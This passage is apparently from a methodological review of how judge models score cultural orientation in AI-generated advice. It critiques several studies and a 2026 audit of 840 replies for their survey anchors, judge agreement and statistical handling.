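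In a better form, the judge gives its evidence before the label. The earlier reply praised the pay and the city but ended "your parents can't manage without you, so stay". The judge could return this record for it.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | Stay |
| Deciding reason, copied from the reply | "your parents can't manage without you" |
| Dominant orientation | Duty-focused |
| Other orientations with real weight | Autonomy |

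A short program can then check that the label is on the permitted list and that the copied words occur in the reply. This catches invented quotations, but not real ones that the judge has misread. When a record fails the check, researchers should run the judge on that reply again and report how many records failed. If they drop the failures and most of those are long, undecided replies, the advice will look more decisive than it was across the full set.

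### Repeated runs, second judges and juries

Running the same judge several times on the same reply shows how stable its label is, but not whether it is right.

A second or third judge helps only if the judges make different mistakes. Suppose three judges each label 80% of replies correctly. If their errors are independent, a majority vote is correct whenever all three or exactly two of them are, so its accuracy is 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or about 90%. If all three mislabel the same replies in the same way, the vote is right 80% of the time, the same as a single judge. Language models learn from much of the same text, so their errors probably overlap, and the gain from extra judges is probably smaller than it would be if the errors were independent.

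A vote over three labels can also split three ways. Researchers need a rule for this before they start, such as sending split cases to a human coder. Averaging scores hides disagreement. A 1 from one judge and a 5 from another average to 3, the same result as when both judges rate a reply as balanced. Researchers can avoid this problem without extra work by keeping each judge's output.

Karinshak and colleagues used human ratings to decide how much each judge should count. Their jury consisted of GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and two Chinese models, Ernie 4.0 and Qwen-72b. A panel of English and Chinese speakers also rated 216 replies, first separately and then by discussing their differences until they had one score per reply. The researchers used 144 of these replies to fit a formula and kept 72 to test it. The formula was

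S = 0.619G + 0.433C − 0.016E + 0.014Q − 0.372L + b

where G, C, E and Q are the scores from GPT-4, Claude, Ernie and Qwen, L is 1 for a reply in Chinese and 0 for one in English, and b is a constant. If GPT-4 raises its score by one point, the final score rises by 0.62. If Ernie does the same, the final score barely moves. The jury of four is in practice a jury of two, both American. This doesn't prove that the Chinese judges were poor. When judges' scores rise and fall together, a formula of this kind can give nearly all the credit to some of them and almost none to the others.

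On the 72 test replies, the formula missed the human score by 0.64 of a point on average and accounted for 88% of the variation in the human scores. But there were only about eight replies for each of the nine dimensions, too few to show whether the jury works for in-group collectivism, the dimension closest to family loyalty. The human panel also settled on a single score for each reply through discussion, so the scores don't show whether its English and Chinese speakers disagreed.

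The language term takes 0.372 of a point off every Chinese reply, because the human panel scored those replies lower than the judges' scores alone would have predicted. On performance orientation, the American models averaged 4.53 and the Chinese models 4.37, a difference the researchers report as statistically significant. Without the deduction, the Chinese average would be 4.74, higher than the American one. A formula fitted without the term would have slightly different weights, so the reversal isn't certain. Still, a single correction, estimated from 144 replies and applied equally to all nine dimensions, may have determined which group scored higher.

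Agarwal and colleagues reused the rubrics and the 1 to 7 scale but replaced the jury with a single judge, GPT-5 Mini. They compared its scores with those of two stronger models, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-v3.2, on a random 500 replies and found a weighted kappa of at least 0.92. They didn't compare it with human coders, on the grounds that Karinshak and colleagues had already validated the prompt. But Karinshak and colleagues had tested a weighted combination of four older models with a correction for language, so their results provide little evidence of how GPT-5 Mini performs on its own.

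The 0.92 is also less demanding than it looks. Quadratic weighted kappa, the version Agarwal and colleagues used, penalises disagreements by their squared size:

κ_w = 1 − (average squared gap between the judges) / (average squared gap expected by chance)

Suppose two judges give identical scores to half the replies and differ by one point on the other half, equally often in each direction. The average squared gap is 0.5. If each judge's scores have a standard deviation of 2, the average squared gap expected by chance is 2² + 2² = 8, and kappa is 1 − 0.5/8, or 0.94, even though the judges match exactly only half the time. With a standard deviation of 1, the same disagreements would give 0.75. Mixing nine dimensions in one sample tends to widen the spread, because models score high on some and low on others. In Karinshak and colleagues' results, for example, the American models averaged 6.8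 on gender egalitarianism and 2.4 on power distance, the acceptance of unequal power.

High agreement among models suggests that the cheaper judge can replace the expensive ones, but all three could still be making the same error.

Agarwal and colleagues did use people in a different test, asking 176 evaluators in India, Brazil and Japan which of two replies was more typical of their country's values. The estimated probability of choosing the trained model's reply over the untrained model's was 0.66 overall, though the result for Brazil alone was not statistically significant. This gives the judge some indirect support, since its scores had also placed the trained models closer to the national profiles. But the researchers had picked the 36 questions on which the judge's scores differed most between the two models, so the test doesn't show whether people would agree with the scores for ordinary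 replies, where the differences are small.

### From labels to a result

When labels are combined, the statistical significance of a result depends on what counts as one observation. Kharchenko and colleagues correlated each country's Hofstede score with the share of replies that favoured the matching value, and marked a correlation of 0.02 as statistically significant. With 36 countries as the observations, a correlation would have to reach about 0.33 to be significant. They seem to have treated thousands of replies as independent observations, although replies to the same request, or for the same country, are likely to resemble each other. Similarly, a thousand replies to ten dilemmas would give a precise picture of advice on those ten but only a rough picture of advice in general.

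The persona results for individualism still meet the stricter standard for GPT-4 (0.39), Command R+ (0.46) and GPT-4o (0.46), but not for Llama 3 (0.18). These models are now outdated, but the lesson about the reference scores still applies. In the data that Kharchenko and colleagues used, Japan is slightly more individualist than the United States, at 62 against 60, yet Command R+ gave individualist answers in 72% of replies for the American persona and 20% for the Japanese one. The researchers attribute this to stereotypes in the training data, and they may be right, but the national score could also measure something that these dilemmas don't, and the labels alone can't show which explanation is correct.

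Comparing judge scores with a national survey has a related weakness. GLOBE's national scores came from people filling in a questionnaire, so any constant bias in the jury's scores would count as part of the gap between the two. Karinshak and colleagues argue that the jury's tendencies in using the scale are not an issue because the same jury scores every model, but this only justifies comparisons between models, provided the tendencies affect all of them alike.

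Agarwal and colleagues rely on this comparison, measuring success as the average distance between a model's scores and a country's. Training reduced that distance by between 16% (Japan) and 28% (India). Yet the five trained models differed from one another by only 0.09 points on average, compared with 0.49 for the five national profiles. Much of the improvement could therefore come from a shift that the models share, which the distance for each country would not reveal on its own. The researchers report this narrowing of differences between models and attribute it to the training method, because another method preserved more of the differences.

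Averages also hide how the replies are spread. Suppose one model's replies all score a balanced 3 on a five-point scale from collectivist to individualist, while half of another model's replies score 1 and half score 5. Both models average 3, but their users would get very different advice. DOVE (2026) avoids this problem by comparing the whole distribution of values in model-written text with the distribution in human-written text. This also compares text with text, rather than with a survey average. But the overall distributions can match even when people and models express the same value in different situations. For example, people might appeal to duty in dilemmas about ageing parents, while a model appeals to it equally often in dilemmas about careers. Comparing the shares dilemma by dilemma would reveal the difference.

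### Fixed categories or categories from the data

All the scoring designs so far fix their dimensions in advance, so they can only measure what the researchers thought to look for. *Values in the Wild*, by Huang, Durmus and colleagues, instead derives its categories from real conversations. From 700,000 conversations with Anthropic's Claude models in February 2025, the researchers kept the 308,210 that called for subjective judgment. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then named the values the assistant expressed in each one, whether by endorsing a user's values, introducing new ones, or implying a value in how it framed the choices. This produced 3,307 different values. The researchers grouped similar values by computer and edited the group names by hand, which gave 266 clusters within 26 larger ones, under five headings.

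The method picks up distinctions that a three-label codebook would miss. "Autonomy" appears as personal autonomy, team autonomy, patient autonomy and learner autonomy, and "filial piety" is among the rarer values on the list. But somebody still has to decide how the names relate to the three labels. For example, "healthy boundaries" appeared unusually often in relationship advice, but the name alone doesn't show whether a boundary protects the user's own plans, which suggests autonomy, or keeps a strained relationship going, which suggests harmony.

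"Unusually often" has a precise meaning here, and it isn't "usually". Huang and colleagues compared how often a value occurred in a type of task with how often it would occur if values and tasks were unrelated:

r = (O − E) / √(E(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂))

O is the observed count, E is the expected count, and p₁ and p₂ are the overall shares of the value and the task. Suppose that out of 1,000 conversations, 100 are relationship advice and 50 mention healthy boundaries. By chance, we would expect 5 to do both. If 20 do, r is 15/√(5 × 0.95 × 0.9), or about 7.3, well above the study's threshold of 4.33, even though 80 of the 100 relationship conversations never mention healthy boundaries. A high r means that a value is more common in one task than in others, but not that it decides the advice.

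A list of values also does not rank them. The model named four values per conversation on average, and the most common, "helpfulness" and "professionalism", describe how an assistant behaves more than what it recommends.

Human reviewers judged the extracted values to be accurate representations of the conversations 98.8% of the time. Checking a model's answer is probably easier than labelling a reply without seeing that answer, because a reviewer may accept a plausible value without noticing that a more important one is missing. Huang and colleagues also warn that Claude may tend to find helpfulness in Claude's replies, and that short English keywords may underrepresent other cultures' ideas.

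| Design | What the coder recorded | Human check of the coding | Use for autonomy, duty and harmony |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kharchenko and colleagues | Which of two options the reply chose | None described | Separates individualist from collectivist choices, with duty and harmony not distinguished |
| Karinshak and colleagues | A weighted jury score from 1 to 7 on one dimension per question | 72 test replies | Shows strength on related dimensions, but not which consideration decided |
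| Agarwal and colleagues | One judge's score from 1 to 7 on the same dimensions | None for the judge's scores | The same, and easier to repeat |
| Huang and colleagues | Several named values per conversation | Reviewers accepted 98.8% | Finds unexpected values, but does not rank them |

The three labels are meant to record what settled the recommendation when considerations conflicted. None of these designs measures that, though a fixed codebook with one dominant label comes closest.

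Emergent coding is most useful before the main coding begins. A researcher could have a model describe, in its own words, the deciding reason in each of a few hundred replies, then check which reasons fit none of the labels. Religious commands and care for someone in pain would probably turn up quickly. The researcher can then add a label or a rule to cover them. The replies used for this should stay out of the final count, because a codebook fits the replies that shaped it better than it fits new ones.

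## What did the 2026 audit of 840 replies find, and how much rests on its judges?

Jeripity Venkata, an independent researcher, released the audit as a preprint in April 2026. It reports that in nearly every country studied, three AI systems gave more individualist advice than local values would predict. The main figure is the judges' score for the advice minus a survey score for the user's country, so it includes any error in either score.

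### Ten dilemmas in ten countries

Besides the eldest child's job abroad, the dilemmas involve a student who hates the degree their parents chose, a wife whose husband wants her to give up her career, an employee who thinks their manager is wrong, an arranged match without feeling, and an unhappy marriage with young children. In the other four, a family opposes therapy, a religious event clashes with a career opportunity, a doctor dismisses the user's doubts, and a relative is harming people outside the family.

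Jeripity Venkata describes the dilemmas as symmetric, with neither option obviously correct, but some lean one way. The user whose family opposes therapy has had severe anxiety for almost a year, has a doctor's recommendation and says they need help. Advisers in many countries would tell this person to go, and a judge could easily score that advice as individualist. The dilemma about the relative is hard to place on a scale from collectivist to individualist, because reporting him would protect strangers, which is closer to duty than to personal autonomy.

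The prompts came in four versions: English with no country named, the local language with no country named, the local language with a sentence such as "I am from India", and English with the same sentence. The United States got only the first version, so its results are based on 30 replies. The other nine countries each got the other three versions and have 90 replies each.

Jeripity Venkata matched each dilemma to one of five World Values Survey questions and converted each country's average answer to the judges' scale of 1 to 5. This converted average is the anchor. If a reply scores 4 and the anchor is 2.5, the gap is +1.5, meaning the advice is more individualist than the country's average survey answer.

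### What the audit found

The average gap was +0.76. It was similar for GPT-5.4 (+0.92) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (+0.89), and smaller for Gemini 2.5 Flash (+0.46). The reported gap was +1.85 for Nigeria, +0.82 for India and −0.43 for Japan, the only country where the advice scored as more collectivist than the survey.

The audit also gives the advice scores and anchors separately, so readers can work out the gap for every country. The results match the reported figures to within about 0.02.

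| Country | Average advice score | Average anchor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 3.91 | 2.05 | +1.86 |
| Russia | 3.96 | 2.76 | +1.19 |
| China | 3.65 | 2.50 | +1.15 |
| Brazil | 4.13 | 3.24 | +0.89 |
| India | 3.04 | 2.22 | +0.82 |
| Germany | 4.22 | 3.51 | +0.70 |
| United States | 4.23 | 3.58 | +0.65 |
| South Korea | 3.87 | 3.34 | +0.54 |
| Mexico | 3.69 | 3.52 | +0.17 |
| Japan | 3.68 | 4.11 | −0.43 |

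Jeripity Venkata writes that the gap is largest for Nigeria and India, but Russia, China and Brazil all have larger gaps than India. Indian users got by far the least individualist advice, with an average almost exactly at the balanced midpoint of the scale. The claim that their advice was too individualist therefore depends entirely on the anchor.

Most of the differences between countries' gaps also come from the anchors. Advice for Nigeria and Japan differs by only 0.23 points, but their gaps differ by 2.29 because their anchors are two points apart.

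By topic, the gap was +1.85 for the wife's career and about +1.8 for the arranged marriage, but −0.26 for challenging the manager. Jeripity Venkata concludes that the models favour individualism in private life and deference at work. Adding the anchors back gives average advice scores of about 4.3 for the wife's career and 3.1 for the manager. The contrast remains in the judges' scores, but it is only a little over half as large as the gaps suggest.

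DeepSeek-V3 also scored the replies on autonomy, authority and family. Autonomy scores were near the top of the scale, at about 4.6 for Claude and GPT-5.4 and 4.4 for Gemini. This is the audit's clearest result but also the hardest to interpret, because the prompt doesn't define autonomy and DeepSeek-V3 may have scored the style of the advice instead of its reasons.

The ordinary significance test (t = 15.65) overstates the precision of the main gap because it treats the 840 replies as independent, though they answer only ten dilemmas. When Jeripity Venkata used statistical models that allow replies to the same dilemma, or for the same country, to resemble each other, Claude's gap remained significant, but its margin of error grew from about 0.16 to as much as 0.45. The preprint wrongly calls the ordinary test conservative in this respect; ignoring these resemblances makes a result look more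 certain than it is.

### Two judges and one short prompt

No human coded any of the replies. Jeripity Venkata calls this a limitation and recommends that native speakers from each culture score a subset.

The two judges' scores correlate at 0.575. Squaring this gives 0.33, so they share about a third of their variation. Averaging the judges helps to some extent. If they are equally reliable and make independent errors, the reliability of their average is

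2r / (1 + r) = (2 × 0.575) / 1.575 ≈ 0.73

This would leave about a quarter of the variation in the combined scores as noise. That is a serious problem for judging a single reply, but it matters less for an average over 840, where random errors mostly cancel out.

A consistent lean in scoring doesn't cancel out, and the judges seem to differ in how high they score. DeepSeek-V3's average on the main scale was about 4.0 and the average of both judges was 3.81, so Llama 3.3 70B must have averaged about 3.6. The main gap would be about +0.95 with DeepSeek-V3 alone and about +0.57 with Llama alone. The DeepSeek-V3 figure is only approximate, but the choice of judge appears to change the gap by more than a third of a point.

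Llama also gave nearly every reply a middling score for autonomy, authority and family. Jeripity Venkata considered these scores unreliable and dropped them, so all the results on those three scales come from one judge. Llama's scores on the main scale still make up half of the headline figure. Its lower average there might mean that it interpreted the advice as less individualist, or that it tended to give middling scores on that scale too.

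The prompt also leaves out the user's dilemma. The judge can usually infer it because replies often restate the problem. When it can't, it has the name of the user's country to guess from.

The country name could bias scores towards a stereotype. It could also bias them the other way if a judge scores advice relative to a presumed Nigerian norm, so that advice encouraging an ordinary degree of independence is rated as extreme.

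The audit's design happens to include a test of whether the country name affects the judges' scores. English is the study language for both Nigeria and the United States, so the prompt that names no country is the same for both. At temperature 0 the replies should be nearly the same too, and the main difference is that the judges believed one user was American and the other Nigerian. The average scores were 4.23 and 4.17, so the country name barely changed the judges' average in this comparison. This is good evidence in the audit's favour, but it covers only 30 replies per country, and upward and downward errors on individual replies could have cancelled out. The comparison also doesn't include Hindi or Japanese replies.

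The anchors matter a lot. In the same comparison, nearly identical advice was too individualist by 0.65 points for Americans and by about 2.1 points for Nigerians.

### One line for four scores

The prompt uses the same one-line scale for all four scores: individualism–collectivism, autonomy, authority and family. This does little harm to the autonomy score, since more autonomy and more individualism lie in the same direction on the scale.

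The two readings of the family score lead to opposite conclusions. The average was 2.77, which is slightly collectivist according to the printed line, meaning that the replies gave family some priority. But a judge that relied on the score's name would give 5 to a reply full of concern for family, so 2.77 would mean that the replies slightly neglected it. Jeripity Venkata uses both readings, describing the family result as collectivist and then saying that the models play down family duty.

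The second reading, that DeepSeek-V3 was scoring attention to family, is more likely because family scores were below the midpoint for the marriage dilemmas, where the advice was among the most individualist in the audit. If a low family score meant collectivism, the same replies would be individualist on one scale and collectivist on the other. Still, the audit can't support both conclusions, that family orientation was collectivist and that the models pushed users away from family.

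The average authority score of 3.15 has the same problem, because it could mean slightly too much deference or slightly too little. The claim that advice about the manager was unusually deferential comes from the main scale, so it doesn't depend on this score.

### What the survey questions asked

The anchors have a more basic fault than the prompt does. Jeripity Venkata identifies the five survey questions by code, but only one of the audit's five descriptions matches the wording that the World Values Survey (2023) lists for that code.

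| Code | Dilemmas | Topic according to the audit | What the survey asked about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q71 | Parents' choice of degree, manager, doctor | Authority | Confidence in the government |
| Q45 | Arranged marriage, unhappy marriage | Divorce | Whether greater respect for authority would be good |
| Q31 | Job abroad, reporting a relative | Obedience | Whether men make better business executives than women |
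| Q75 | Wife's career | Gender | Confidence in universities |
| Q6 | Therapy, religious event | Religion | Importance of religion in life |

These could be misprints, with the correct data behind the wrong codes. For at least two of the questions, the numbers indicate otherwise. The conversion formula is

anchor = 1 + 4 × (x − x_min) / (x_max − x_min)

where x is the country's average answer and x_min and x_max are the two ends of the scale. Answers to Q45 run from 1 (greater respect for authority would be a good thing) to 3 (a bad thing). The average is 1.100 in the World Values Survey (2024) data for Nigeria, 2.794 in the World Values Survey data for Japan and 1.564 in those for the United States. With Nigeria and Japan as the two ends, the American anchor is 1 + 4 × 0.464 / 1.694, or 2.10. The audit's American anchor for "divorce" is also 2.10.

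The anchors for "obedience" pass a similar test. On whether men make better executives, the average answer was 3.37 in Germany, 3.24 in the United States and 2.68 in China. The distance from Germany to the United States is 18% of the distance from Germany to China, as it is for the audit's anchors of 5.00, 4.65 and 3.08. The audit appears to have compared advice to an eldest child about ageing parents with views on female executives. The survey's question on whether children have a duty to care for an ill parent would have been a much better choice.

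The "gender" anchors also look strange as a measure of attitudes to women's careers. Germany scores 2.09, which would make it more traditional than Nigeria at 2.40 or Russia at 2.75. Germany's low score makes more sense if the question was about universities, since about three quarters of German respondents had at least quite a lot of confidence in them.

Contrary to the abstract, the anchors don't measure "what people in each country actually believe" about these dilemmas. Some of the questions are still related to the subject. For example, a country where people want more respect for authority may well be less accepting of divorce.

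GPT-4o checked the matching but didn't catch the error. It assigned the ten dilemmas to the five survey variables and agreed with the author on seven, for a kappa of 0.62. The reported disagreements are about topics, such as whether a dilemma concerns obedience or divorce. Such a check can show whether a dilemma about marriage belongs under "divorce", but not whether Q45 is about divorce.

### Scores stretched to the ends of the scale

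Seven country anchors are exactly 1.00 or 5.00. According to the preprint, these countries' averages fall at the lowest or highest possible answer, but that would require every respondent in each country to give the same extreme answer. In Nigeria, 91% of respondents said that greater respect for authority would be a good thing, which would give an anchor of 1.20, not 1.00. Japan's anchor would be 4.59 instead of 5.00.

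The arithmetic for the American anchor suggests that the conversion used the lowest and highest country averages as the ends of its scale, instead of the lowest and highest possible answers. This stretches the differences between countries. For example, Mexico gets 5.00 on the question about confidence in the government, and 54% of its respondents had none at all. With the possible answers as the ends, its anchor would be about 4.10. Since three of the ten dilemmas use this question, this correction alone would raise Mexico's gap from +0.17 to about +0.44.

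Anchors at the ends of the scale also limit the possible results. When the anchor is 5.00, no advice can be more individualist than the survey, so the gap can only be zero or negative. This applies to four of Japan's ten dilemmas: the two about marriage and those about therapy and the religious event. For Nigeria's two marriage dilemmas, the anchor is 1.00, so the gap can only be zero or positive.

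Jeripity Venkata interprets the Japanese result as a sign that AI systems have absorbed an outdated stereotype of a group-minded Japan. The stereotype may exist, but this comparison is poor evidence for it. Jeripity Venkata partly relies on the claim that the Japanese accept divorce, but the question behind that claim was about respect for authority. In its summary of the Japanese results, the World Values Survey notes that respondents "dislike 'authority'", so the high anchor may reflect a reaction to the word itself. Jeripity Venkata also recalculated Japan's gap without the marriage and gender dilemmas, and it widened to −0.48, but this check keeps the two religion dilemmas, where Japan's anchor is also 5.00.

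India's anchor for the wife's career is 2.08 in the text and 1.00 in the table of anchors. The 2.08 is India's average over all five questions, apparently used by mistake in a worked example. The analysis itself seems to have used the table's anchors, because they reproduce India's reported gap of +0.82.

A gap of zero wouldn't necessarily mean that the advice fits, even with the right questions and the right ends, because the audit doesn't show that an anchor of 2.5 and an advice score of 2.5 mean the same thing.

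### If the judges score half a point too high

Jeripity Venkata warns that both judges may share the individualist bias of the models they scored, which could inflate the scores. This bias could also lower the scores if a judge treats individualist advice as the norm and rates it as balanced.

Suppose both judges score every reply 0.5 points too high. The average gap would fall from 0.76 to 0.26. Claude's would fall to 0.39, which is less than its margin of error of 0.45 under the most conservative of the clustered statistical models. GPT-5.4's would fall to 0.42 and Gemini's to −0.04, so Gemini's advice would no longer count as too individualist. GPT-5.4 would still be 0.46 points above Gemini, because the same half point comes off both. The half-point error is hypothetical but not extreme, since the two judges' averages seem to be about 0.4 apart.

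The claim that Japan is the only exception is fragile. If the judges score more than 0.17 points too high, Mexico's true gap is also negative, and if they score more than 0.43 points too low, Japan's true gap is positive.

| Finding | Effect of a constant error in the judges | Depends on the survey anchors? |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is 0.76 points more individualist than local values | The size changes by the full error | Yes |
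| Japan is the only country with a negative gap | Can fail in either direction | Yes |
| Nigeria has the largest gap | None on the ranking | Yes |
| Autonomy scores are near the ceiling | The level changes | No |
| Gemini's advice is less individualist than Claude's or GPT-5.4's | None | No |
| Indian users get the least individualist advice | None | No |
| Naming the user's country makes advice less individualist on average | None | No |

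The audit's comparisons between groups of replies depend on neither the anchors nor the judges' overall level. These findings are more modest than the headline but better supported. One is that Gemini scored lower, though the audit doesn't test explanations for this. Jeripity Venkata suggests that multilingual training lowered Gemini's score, and that Claude scored higher because Anthropic trains it on written principles that include autonomy. GPT-5.4 scored slightly higher than Claude, so those principles can't be the whole explanation.

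The comparisons are reliable only if the judges' error is the same for every group, and it might differ by language. With the country named in both cases, Claude scored 0.14 points lower when the prompt was in the local language than when it was in English, and Gemini scored 0.14 points higher. Jeripity Venkata concludes that the two models respond to language in opposite ways. But the judges presumably read Hindi replies in one case and English replies in the other. If they score the same advice 0.14 points higher when it isn't in English, Gemini didn't respond to language at all and Claude's response was twice as large as it appeared. If they score it 0.14 points lower, Claude didn't respond and Gemini's response was twice as large. Either error would leave the difference between the two models unchanged. The evidence for each model's shift is also statistically weak. After a correction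 for testing three models, which the audit applies to its main results but not here, Gemini's shift is no longer significant and Claude's is borderline.

The effect of naming the country is more convincing. In the local language, adding "I am from [country]" lowered the average score from 3.94 to 3.74, although the score rose in Portuguese and slightly in German. In Nigeria, where everything was in English, the average fell from 4.17 to 3.77. The judges knew the country in every case, so that knowledge can't explain the drop. But a reply to someone who says they are Nigerian is more likely to mention Nigerian families or customs, and the judges may have scored those remarks as collectivist even when the recommendation stayed the same.

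## How closely do judge models agree with human coders?

No published study appears to have tested a judge model against human coders on autonomy, duty and harmony. Researchers have tested judge models on related properties, such as whether advice follows a local norm, whether an interviewer sounds like an outsider, and how cautious a reply is. The models' agreement with human coders ranged from nearly as high as a second person's to no better than chance.

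### Checking a reply against a written norm

The test closest to advice comes from *The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026), which asked language models for advice on everyday situations from 75 countries, such as what a host in Indonesia should do with a wrapped present. Two judge models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen-3.6-27B, then labelled each reply as aligned, partially aligned or misaligned with a documented norm, in this case that hosts don't open presents straight away. Three people each labelled 35 replies using the same information as the judges. Twenty of those replies were common to all three people, giving 105 human labels for 65 different replies. The human labels matched the Gemma judge's 85.7% of the time (kappa 0.72) and the Qwen judge's 86.7% of the time (kappa 0.73).

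The judge models were stricter than the human coders. When a judge labelled a reply aligned, the human coders agreed 96% of the time, so the disagreements were mostly about replies the judge had not labelled aligned. A study that used these judges would probably underestimate the share of aligned advice.

Using both judges wouldn't have solved this. They gave the same label to 94.4% of all replies in the study. If that rate also held for the human-labelled replies, the judges differed from each other in about 6 of the 105 comparisons, while each differed from the people in 14 or 15. So in at least about nine cases, both judges must have given the same label and the person a different one.

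In *CURE*, Vo and Koyejo (2026) had GPT-5 grade the explanations that ten language models gave for their judgments about cultural norms. Three trained annotators rated 400 of the responses with the same rubrics. On whether the answer was correct, kappa was 0.79 between the judge and the annotators and 0.82 among the annotators. The judge and annotators also rated whether an explanation covered the whole norm, applied to the right subgroup, showed an understanding of a symbol's cultural meaning, and connected the person, the situation and the norm. The correlations between judge and annotators on these ratings ranged from 0.72 to 0.81. The paper describes these grades as scores from 0 to 1, but the judge prompts it prints call for yes-or-no answers, so it isn't clear exactly what the correlations compare.

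Vo and Koyejo also examined the 78 responses with the largest disagreements. About 38% of these concerned fine distinctions between subgroups, and 24% arose because length was mistaken for logical consistency. Correcting for length raised the correlation on consistency from 0.75 to 0.81, although the gain may not fully carry over to new responses if the researchers measured it on the same 400 responses. Another 32% involved conflicting norms whose relative priority in the culture was unstated. Orientation labels depend on the same kind of priority, so judge models may also disagree with human coders on those labels.

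In both studies, the judge usually had a specific norm or symbol to compare the reply with. A coder of orientation has only a general definition of duty from the codebook, and has to work out whether duty was the deciding reason for a particular piece of advice.

### Inferring a stance

*InsideOut* (Wan, Chen and Chang, 2025) gave its judges a less definite task. Language models wrote scripts of interviews with people in ten countries, and the judges labelled whether the interviewer sounded like an outsider to the interviewee's culture. Two college students labelled 100 of the scripts and reached a kappa of 0.60 with each other. With 100 scripts and labels split about evenly, the margin of error is roughly ±0.16. The researchers tried seven judges and chose the best, o4-mini, which scored 0.53. Three small open models scored 0.14, 0.09 and −0.16.

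The 0.53 isn't directly comparable with the 0.60. It is a Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two coders, and it covers both students as well as the judge. One of the three pairs in the calculation is therefore the two students. Treating the result as the average of the three pairs, which is roughly right, gives

(0.60 + 2x) / 3 = 0.53, so x ≈ 0.50

where x is the judge's average agreement with a student. By the same reasoning, a judge that agreed with the students only by chance would still score about 0.20. Four of the seven judges scored lower than that.

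Even 0.50 may slightly overstate the agreement, since the researchers picked the best of seven judges on the same 100 scripts. But the judge's prompt was a single yes-or-no question, while the students were told to look for telling words, framing and assumptions. A proper codebook for the judge might have raised agreement.

Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, compared five qualities in one study, which makes it easier to see what is difficult for judge models. In the study, 151 people rated 300 replies from 25 language models, with about three ratings per reply. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rated the same replies on the same statements, except that none of them rated replies from its own company's models.

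On single replies, the correlation between judge models and human coders was 0.60 for guardedness but only 0.14 for deference. Deference here is toward the user, not parents or elders, and means keeping to what the user asked and withholding judgment. A likely reason for the difference is that a coder can point to a refusal or a warning in the text, but has to imagine what else a reply could have said to decide whether it withholds judgment.

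The table shows all five qualities. The first two columns give intraclass correlations, which measure agreement between scores, and the last gives ordinary correlations.

| Quality | Reliability of people's average score for a reply | Judges and people, single replies | Judges and people, averages per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardedness (cautious, quick to refuse) | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.78 |
| Verbosity (adds what nobody asked for) | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
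| Responsiveness (adapts to the user) | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| Boldness (original, opinionated) | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.57 |
| Deference (keeps to the request) | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.38 |

Goodall and colleagues found a similar contrast when seven models coded descriptions of rituals. They measured performance with F1, which combines precision (P), the share of the features a model reports that are really there, with recall (R), the share of the features really there that it reports:

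F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A score of 1 is perfect. The best models scored above 0.60 on the purpose of a ritual, such as a funeral or an initiation, and on movements such as dancing, which ethnographers usually state outright. Scores were below 0.30 on features that the reader has to infer, such as psychological discomfort or emotional arousal. The best average across all features was 0.41, though the paper gives 0.47 elsewhere.

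The low scores on inferred features don't show that people would have done better. One expert's labels were the standard for nearly all of these features, so a model could lose points by disagreeing with a reading that a second expert would also have rejected. The models also had definitions of the features but no detailed codebook with worked examples.

Agreement is generally higher when the text states a feature than when a reader has to infer it. But abstract concepts can still be easy to code. In Vo and Koyejo's study, the meaning of cultural symbols had the highest agreement of the four qualities, both among the people and between the people and the judge. This may be because the rubric named the symbol and listed what a good explanation had to contain. A written criterion that coders can check against particular words seems to help.

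People also find values harder to code. Arif and colleagues had three annotators check their scenarios. Agreement on Gwet's AC2, another chance-corrected measure, was 0.78 overall but 0.63 on whether a scenario reflected its assigned value.

### Medians and missed labels

The study closest to an orientation score, *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues, 2026), used debate statements instead of advice. The statements came from the website Kialo and included the claim that wealthy countries should provide a universal basic income. Four language models, each prompted in English and Chinese, first voted on whether a statement was relevant to each of Hofstede's cultural dimensions. They then scored the cultural orientation that agreeing with the statement would indicate, for example from −2 (strongly collectivist) to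 +2 (strongly individualist). Four people checked 81 pairs of statement and dimension, drawn from a sample of 56 statements.

On individualism, two annotators' scores differed by an average of 1.20 points, while the annotators' median score differed from the models' median score by only 0.52. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the first compares individual scores and the second compares medians, which reduce the effect of individual differences. The smaller gap therefore doesn't show that the models were closer to the annotators than the annotators were to one another. Suppose four annotators score a statement −1, 1, 1 and 2. The six possible pairs differ by 1.5 points on average, but the median is 1. If the models' median is also 1, the gap between the medians is zero despite the annotators' disagreement.

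Comparing the models with a second panel of four people would be fairer. Negru and colleagues didn't have one, but we can roughly estimate how much two panels would differ. If annotators' errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the median of four scores varies about 55% as much as a single score. Two panels would then differ by about 0.55 × 1.20, or 0.66, on individualism.

| Dimension | Two people | Two panels of four people (estimate) | Models and the human panel |
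|---|---|---|---|
| Individualism | 1.20 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| Motivation towards achievement | 1.18 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Power distance | 1.16 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Indulgence (free enjoyment of life) | 0.69 | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| Uncertainty avoidance | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Long-term orientation | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.33 |

By this estimate, the models did about as well as a second human panel would have on the three dimensions where people disagreed most. On indulgence and uncertainty avoidance, where people agreed more, the models probably did worse than a second panel would have. These estimates are imprecise because the scale has only four possible scores and each dimension had about 13 or 14 pairs. The models' result on individualism still looks respectable, but much less impressive than the comparison of 0.52 with 1.20 suggests.

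The check of the first step has a different weakness. The annotators saw only the pairs that the models had labelled relevant, and confirmed 94.65% of them. This measures precision but not recall. Suppose 30 of 100 replies are duty-focused, but a judge labels only 12 replies as duty, all correctly. Annotators checking those 12 would confirm them all, but the study would report a duty share of 12% instead of 30%.

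Negru and colleagues say they are less concerned about omissions because their dataset is already large. That is reasonable for a collection of test statements, where omitting a usable one does little harm. But an audit of advice counts the labels, so omissions change the result. The omissions are also unlikely to be random. A judge model will probably catch "you owe it to your mother" more often than "who would drive your mother to the clinic?", which implies an obligation without naming one.

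### Single replies and averages

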